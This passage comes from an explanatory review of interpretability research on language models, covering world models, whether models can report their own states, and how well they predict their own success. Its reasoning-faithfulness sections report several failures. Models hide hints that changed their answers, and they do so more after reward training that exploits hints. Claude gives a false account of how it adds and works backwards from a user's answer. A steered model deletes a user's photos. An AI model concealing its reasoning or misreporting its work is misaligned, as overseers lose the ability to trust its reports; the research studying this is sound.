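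The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so Claude declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this response. But if the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. Other features, for Jordan and for sport in general, make "basketball" probable.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features for the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features failed to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only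 part of the mechanism.

The circuit can misfire. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, Claude declined to answer the question about Karpathy too.

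The circuit seems to respond to whether the name is familiar, which is a useful but imperfect sign of whether Claude knows the answer. People make a similar mistake when they feel sure they know an actor's films and then can't name one. This gives a mechanism for some of the errors that Kalai and colleagues explain statistically. Post-training has taught the model to hold back its guesses, but a familiar name can release them even when the model doesn't know the answer. Recognizing a name is also a very limited kind of self-knowledge, and the study that described this circuit also found that Claude's account of how it adds two numbers is false.

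### The street map of Manhattan

A successful intervention tests only a few changes to a representation, so it doesn't show whether the whole representation is coherent. Making legal moves doesn't show this either. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates the second point with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

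Researchers trained transformers on directions for journeys between intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and the turns in between. After training on shortest routes, a network produced a valid route for 99% of new pairs of places, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could read the current intersection from the network's activity 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

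Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both routes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this network scored 0.10. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by another network's routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also added random errors to correct routes at the rate that network made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors can't explain the result. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa describes the network as "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn".

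The incoherence made the network less reliable when it had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

A network trained on random journeys did far better. It still completed 97% of routes when half of its turns were replaced, and it scored 0.50 on the comparison of routes. This is probably because shortest routes contain no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. Both networks learned by predicting the next token, so the training objective alone can't explain the bad map, and the training examples mattered a great deal.

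The same was true of Othello. A model trained on computer-generated games coped almost perfectly with forced random moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Vafa and colleagues also gave ordinary language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it gave the same treatment to different clues with the same implications. Because GPT-4 is old, this is better evidence that a system can answer well despite an incoherent world model than that current systems have incoherent world models.

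### From Kepler to Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newtonian mechanics. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

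The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of correct forces and tested how it extended them to new cases. A network that already represented the quantities in Newton's law should do this easily. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they got a different one for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance between the bodies. The task was possible, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

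In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three chatbots from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten of the forces, and asked for the other forces. Most of the results were poor. The chatbots could surely recite the relevant law, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise where the law applied. These chatbots are also much weaker than the model that did so well on TheoPhysEval.

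*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) partly explains the failure. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens are unrelated at the start of training, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

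They therefore trained new networks on ordinary continuous coordinates, with some random noise added to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions a network could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, which comes from the force, bends the path.

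When the network's context held only two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the probes recovered the ellipse better (0.998) than the force (about 0.9). A network with a long context can fit an ellipse to the path and predict the next position by following it. This gave better predictions than calculating forces, because a long stretch of path averages out the noise.

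So the orbit result shows that prediction leads to whatever predicts best with the available data, which may be a different law from the one a physicist wants. It doesn't rule out that prediction can lead to a physical law. However, Liu and colleagues only read the networks' activity and didn't change it. The sun's mass never varied in their simulations, so the planet's position alone determines the force, and some trace of the force would be readable in almost any network that tracked position. Showing that the two-position network predicts by calculating forces would require intervening on its activity.

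### Three levels of understanding

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping connections and sort the findings into three levels. At the level of concepts, a network connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to photos and to descriptions in several languages. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge.

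Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts and updating those facts when necessary. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the Othello board.

Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. Their example is a small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all new sums right. It had learned to represent numbers as angles and combine them with formulas such as

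cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Angles start again after a full turn, just as hours do, so the network no longer needed the list of examples.

The scheme works well for Claude's mistake about Karpathy. Claude had the concept of Karpathy but lacked the relevant fact, and the circuit responded to the concept as if Claude also had the fact. The rhyme is harder to classify. Planning it uses concepts, but a plan for an unwritten line is neither a fact about the world nor a general principle.

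The Manhattan taxi network is harder to classify. It tracked the taxi's location, which looks like an up-to-date representation of the world, but it had no coherent map in which to place that location. If tracking is enough for the middle level, the network qualifies even though no driver could use its map. If the level also requires coherence, probes and a few interventions can't establish that a network qualifies, and the Othello model trained on championship games may not qualify either.

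A network that fits ellipses to orbits has found a compact rule that works for new planets. This seems to meet the definition of principled understanding, the top level, even though the rule doesn't describe forces. Principled understanding therefore has to be relative to a range of questions, and anyone who claims that a model has it should specify which ones.

Beckmann and Queloz can accept much of this, because they describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in quality and operate at the same time. For example, some models contain a circuit for logical inference but are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sound absurd, because other mechanisms outweigh the circuit. This description fits the experiments in which familiar wording affected performance on tasks where it should have been irrelevant. But it also makes the scheme difficult to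 refute, since one can always blame a failure on a shallower mechanism. The levels are much more useful for describing a particular mechanism on a particular task than for grading a whole model.

### How much of the black box remains

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the nearest thing to a figure for how much such methods explain, but it doesn't mean that they explain a quarter of Claude's behaviour. The researchers chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, and they say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure also comes from a small model in March 2025, so it may not apply to the models of late 2026.

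The imitation network leaves gaps that the researchers can't interpret. It also takes as given which earlier tokens Claude draws on at each step, without explaining why. A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand broadly how Claude handles one prompt, before running any tests. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

"Black box" is therefore still a fair description of most of what a large language model does, especially for a user who sees only its output. But researchers can find out some of what happens inside, and there is more there than word statistics. For safety, what remains unknown matters more than what has been found. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no sign of a dangerous mechanism with their method would be only very weak evidence that a model was safe, because they could easily have missed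 it.

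## Can models report their own states and reasons

When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model produces the explanation the same way it produces any other text. Its training text is full of people explaining why they bought a car or how they solved a sum, so an explanation that sounds right is probable whether or not it is true of the model. Post-training doesn't automatically help, because people who rate a chatbot's explanation can judge whether it makes sense but can't see what happened in the network.

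Self-reports can still be true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "known answer" features affect whether it says it knows something, so that statement depends partly on Claude's own state. A model can also be right about itself without any such link. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on philosophical work about testimony to set two conditions for treating a machine's self-report as evidence. The reported state must have caused the report, and the report must be about that state.

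### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest known case of a false explanation concerns how Claude answers "What is 36+59?" The researchers who traced Claude's rhymes found that two groups of features work in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

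When the researchers asked Claude how it had got this answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign of it in the network. Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations. It learned to add because training rewarded the right digits, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

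The graph shows only part of Claude's activity, so it can't strictly rule out carrying elsewhere. But Claude's explanation, though arithmetically correct, leaves out both routes the researchers found.

### Reasoning text and planted hints

Reasoning text looks more promising than an explanation after the fact, because the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as context, but it can still mislead. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. Claude can't calculate such a cosine directly. Its reasoning text gave 0.8, although the true value (in radians) is about 0.755. The graph showed that Claude had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by the 5 that came next in the problem. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. But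 on a problem with the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the same model did calculate the root.

Tracing a single case like this takes a lot of work, so most researchers use a quicker test. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it.

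In the best-known study, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. This makes sense if the reward depends on the answer, because then it doesn't make disclosure more likely.

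Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. They answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. Among these cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's family and training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

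The disclosure rate also depends on the type of hint and on how disclosure is measured. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies don't mean much.

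In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short, and the models weren't asked what had influenced it. Either way, a user who sees only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning as in Codex, learns less than they would from the full reasoning text.

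Reasoning text seems to have become more informative. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without that training. The hint test is also a rather harsh test of reasoning text, because a model can copy a hinted letter without writing any reasoning. A long calculation does require written reasoning, since each step depends on the last. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed, but that models also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Reasoning text is therefore better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of what influenced its answer to a short question.

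### Confabulation in people

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was the most popular, but none of the shoppers gave its position as a reason. Van Duijn and colleagues note that many similar experiments found people confidently giving reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes of their choices. Psychologists call this confabulation. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes later experiments in which researchers secretly switched the option a person had chosen. Many people didn't notice, and some gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

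The shoppers explained their choices incorrectly even though they understood what stockings are, so a false explanation isn't evidence that the speaker lacks understanding. Similarly, Claude's false account of how it adds is evidence against its self-knowledge, but not against its ability to add.

The comparison with people doesn't make a model's explanations any more trustworthy. Nisbett and Wilson wrote about people's reports of what caused their judgements. People are much better at reporting other things, such as whether they are hungry or what they are thinking about, and it is an open question whether models have a comparable ability.

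### Privileged access and second-order computation

You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use this example to explain privileged access, which is information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. They say a language model has privileged access to a fact if its internal states encode the fact and nobody could reliably recover it from the model's input and output alone.

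A dispute about temperature shows why the definition matters. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues (2025) then asked models to write a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one, whatever the real setting. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from this and other studies that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

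Temperature is particularly hard for a model to sense because the setting lies outside the network and can affect it only through the tokens the system picks. In principle, a model could still have an advantage over an observer by comparing those tokens with the probabilities it had given them, but the models in Song's experiments showed no such advantage. The disagreement is also partly about words, since Comsa and Shanahan define introspection less strictly than Song and colleagues do.

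In some experiments that seem to show models reading their own activity, the models may also be relying only on the text. In one, researchers calculated a score related to morality from a model's activity as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and sorted the sentences into two groups by score. After seeing some examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers could do this at least as well from the words alone. When they used a score based on random labels instead, the model's accuracy fell to nearly the level of always guessing the more common group.

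Aoki and colleagues tested models' control over their internal activity instead of prediction. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times, and after each repetition it received a score calculated from its internal activity. The wording couldn't change, so the model could raise the score only by changing that activity. Four models showed small effects in some settings but no reliable control.

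Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. The network must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a network's activity passes a threshold. The message could be reliable, and an outsider seeing only the input couldn't have produced it, but the rule doesn't represent the activity as its own state.

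This standard may be too strict for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know when someone has tampered with a network would accept any rule that worked, whether or not it counted as introspection. The standard matters more if the engineer hopes that a model that passes one test can also report other states, since a threshold rule can report only one thing.

### Learned preferences

A better test gives the model a fact about itself that common sense can't supply. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters with randomly generated preferences, and found that the models could report these preferences accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of models. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who has to choose between washing machines with five attributes,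 such as noise and price. Samsa picks the machine with the higher value of

U(x) = Σ_i p_i · (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where x_i is the machine's value on attribute i, the fraction shows where that value falls within the attribute's range, and p_i is the weight that Samsa gives to the attribute.

Suppose only two attributes count, capacity with a weight of 3 and noise with a weight of −1. A machine at 80% of the range for capacity and 90% for noise scores 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5. A machine at 50% for capacity and 20% for noise scores 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so Samsa chooses the first.

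The training examples contained only such choices and never stated the weights. The researchers asked the model for the weights in a separate conversation, so it couldn't work them out from its earlier answers. They then compared these reports with the weights implied by the model's choices.

A model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it chose. Early in training, its choices closely matched the intended preferences (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, the correlation rose to 0.92 for the choices and 0.83 for the reports, although the training never included reports. When the researchers compared models of different sizes, all became about equally good at choosing, but only the largest showed signs of this late improvement in its reports. For the models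 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, meaning that they tended to be opposite to them.

Atkinson and colleagues also trained 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences, then compared their networks. In the accurate models, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing were more likely to matter for reporting too (a similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the inaccurate ones). Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers also made its reports much more accurate. The researchers suggest that a network can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to use.

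Claude's explanation of addition came from a different process than the addition itself, whereas these reports seem to share a cause with the behaviour they describe. But the results don't show that the model observes itself choosing. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues noted that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge. A driver can know from experience that they brake early without noticing it each time. An outsider who saw enough of the model's choices could also calculate the weights, as the researchers did, so the model has an advantage only over someone who sees just the conversation in which it gives its report.

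### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tried to find out whether a model can report a state while it is in that state. The method, concept injection, works like this:

1. Record the activity in one layer when the prompt is "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activity for other words. The difference stands for the concept of bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and that they do so on half of the trials.
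3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the pattern to the activity in that layer at a chosen strength, as in the Othello experiments.
4. Count a reply as a success only if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept and makes the claim before it mentions the concept.

The order of events in step 4 matters because a network with "bread" added to its activity tends to write about bread anyway. The model could then detect from its own reply that something was wrong, as any reader could. The concept of bread does not itself make the word "yes" more likely.

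At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. One was that the injections made Claude say "yes" to everything, but they didn't increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was no. To test whether Claude said "yes" as an excuse to talk about bread, another version of the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Claude still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then Claude noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

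In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, Claude could lose track of the question or produce garbled text. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the name of the concept, not Claude's descriptions of how the thought felt. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

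A second experiment was closer to a normal conversation. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activity before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude must have used its earlier activity as well as the text to answer.

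A success rate of 20% is too low for a monitoring tool. The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it were 1%, and something unusual happened in one conversation in 1,000, the model would raise about 50 false alarms for every real detection.

### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

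The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had a vague idea of the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection just before Qwen began its reply. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. In their view, the guess is sometimes right because the injection pushes the model towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation.

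Their controls were also less clean than Lindsey's. At one of the more favourable settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It agreed more often that it had detected an injected thought, so a bias towards answering yes doesn't explain the whole result. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

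Singh and colleagues questioned whether even the detection depends on internal states. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activity" and "something here is odd" are true on the same trials. They therefore added trials with a misleading prompt, such as a statement that the model is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. These prompts make the situation odd, but nobody directly alters the network's activity.

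Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified the misleading prompts as injected thoughts, possibly because the only other option was "no injection". But when Singh and colleagues added an option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This is good evidence that a model can pass Lindsey's test without recognising that its activity has been intervened on. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show these models can't introspect. A person may correctly notice feeling uneasy without knowing whether the cause is the news or too much coffee. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the version of Claude that Lindsey tested, which might do better.

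*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since described part of the mechanism in the open model Gemma 3 27B. "Gate" features make the model answer "No" by default. Many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers each respond to a different kind of change from an injection, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results. The gating resembles Claude's "can't answer" circuit, which also produces a default answer unless other features suppress it.

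The ability to detect a thought comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting one about 40% of the time, whether or not it was there. In another model, OLMo, detection became reliable only after training on pairs of better and worse replies, because training to imitate good replies wasn't enough.

But post-training also seems to hide some of the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activity that underlies refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues also report that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it accurate information in the prompt about how introspection works.

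These experiments show that a model's internal state can affect what it says about itself. When researchers change the state, the report changes, and in Gemma they can trace part of the causal path between the two. The experiments don't show that the link is dependable, since changing the prompt can take the same model from missing nearly every injection to detecting a good share of them. The circuit in Gemma also responds in much the same way to many kinds of disturbance, so it looks more like Singh's threshold rule than a representation of a particular thought.

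### States that models fail to report

Some things inside a network are easy to detect, so reporting them correctly proves little. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them and asked which one it was. Before any post-training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. This is far higher than Claude's 20%, but a linear probe could find the disturbed sentence 99.1% of the time. Even in the untrained network, with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. A disturbance evidently leaves traces throughout a network, and a model that reports one may have no access to anything subtler. OLMo's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the disturbance was in a slightly later layer.

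The opposite also happens, as Ferrara (2026) found in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Earlier researchers had identified a "pain direction", a pattern of activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara added this pattern to three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and, if so, what. As a control, the models saw the text they had written under the pattern's influence, but with the pattern removed, to show how much of the report could be inferred from the text alone.

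The models almost never named pain more often than the text alone would explain. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, didn't name it in any of 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern active while the model answered the question made little difference. At about the strength the earlier researchers had used, at most 1.9% of replies named pain.

However, the information was present in the model, since a linear probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy at the point where the model began its report. The pattern also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photos and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photos in 80–83% of trials with the pain pattern and in 16–29% with the sadness pattern.

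The models might be right not to call this state pain. When they had to complete the phrase "I feel", the pattern led to words such as "guilty" and "worthless" and never to words for physical pain. But this can't explain why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports. Training to deny feelings can't fully explain it either, because versions of the Qwen models without that training also failed to name the state. The experiment doesn't show whether the models feel anything, but it does show that a model's denial is poor evidence that a state is absent, even when the state is affecting its actions.

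Reports about failed recall can be just as uninformative. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), models that couldn't produce a word could say either that it was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. If these reports were useful, models would give the tip-of-the-tongue answer mainly for words they could still recognise. When the researchers asked right after a wrong answer, the odds of that answer were only 1.06 times as high for words the model could recognise as for words it couldn't.

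Developers can make a model's reports of a particular state more reliable. Language models can run at different levels of numerical precision, and an ordinary model can't tell which one it is using. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) describes two models with an implanted sense of their own precision. One named its precision correctly in 99.9% of trials and the other in 98.9%, compared with 11.5% for an ordinary model, which is about chance. Ferrara likewise trained the two smaller models to report the pain pattern, and they did so correctly on every new task. The training text was identical in all conditions, so the models could only have learned to do this from their internal activity.

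That skill didn't carry over well to other states. When Ferrara trained models to report some states and tested them on others, the models often answered that nothing had changed. Otherwise, they mostly named a similar state from their training.

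## Can models predict their own answers, conduct and success

A model might forecast whether its answer to a question will be right, how often it would misbehave in some situation, or whether it will complete a task. These forecasts are easier to check than reports about inner states, because researchers can run the model and see what happens.

A model that is good at predicting its answers, its conduct or its success isn't necessarily good at predicting the other two. It could accurately predict which capitals it has memorised but not how often it gives in to a pushy user. Success at a programming job also depends on things outside the model, such as the existing code and the tests the new code must pass.

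### Ranking tasks without knowing the odds

Forecasts can be useful even when they are badly calibrated. What matters then is discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures, whatever the average level of the scores. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). As *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains, this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

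AUROC = (1 / (|A| · |B|)) · Σ_a Σ_b [1(a > b) + ½ · 1(a = b)]

Here A is the set of scores for successes, B is the set of scores for failures, and 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent gives scores of 90% and 70% to two jobs that it completes, and 80% and 60% to two that it fails. The success has the higher score in three of the four pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Halving all four scores would leave the AUROC at 0.75, because it depends only on their order.

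*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) has a striking example. A model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and then tried to do it. Its average forecast was 62%, but it resolved nine of them, or 10%. Its AUROC was nevertheless 0.71:

| Forecast | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
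| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

These forecasts were much too high, but they could still help someone with limited time choose which conjectures to try. The 26 conjectures with forecasts of at least 70% included six of the nine successes.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The model scored 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09, but it would not have helped in choosing a conjecture.

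### Knowing which answers are right

The best-known study of whether models can judge their own knowledge is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. The model was much better at comparing the options than at telling whether any of them was right.

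For questions without answer options, the model first wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. The researchers used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was typically close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

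Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. In the paper's example, the attempts to name the third US president are Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. The repetition is a hint that Jefferson is the best candidate.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to forecast their success before answering. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question, so if 20 were right, the correct forecast was 67%. On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On new kinds of task, calibration was often poor, and the AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for programming, 0.62 for school maths problems and 0.61 for completing stories.

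An AUROC of 0.86 doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge, because the model may just be recognising hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of about the same ability that were trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at forecasting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, so the forecasts probably reflected mostly how difficult the questions were.

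They also briefly looked at a model post-trained on human ratings. It seemed badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 99% into 86%. It never changes which of two such answers the model is more confident about, so the post-training had mostly inflated the model's confidence rather than disrupted that ranking.

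Later work has confirmed that models tend to be better calibrated before post-training than after it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether the confidence of models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in the meaning of an answer, rather than its exact wording, matched their accuracy. Nearly all the models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered directly. Model size made little difference, unlike in Kadavath's experiments. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could reasoning before answering. On maths questions, models without post-training became underconfident when they reasoned first.

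Post-training makes models overconfident for several reasons. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the reward models that stand in for human raters often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests also reward guessing. Training on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that such training raised confidence and worsened overconfidence on maths problems. Even before this training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was over 30 percentage points in every model tested.

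Rewarding models directly for calibration has often made them worse at reasoning, and they still become overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports better calibration with little loss of reasoning ability. Its method penalises confidence in wrong answers and uses the model's confidence in its reasoning to adjust its confidence in the answer.

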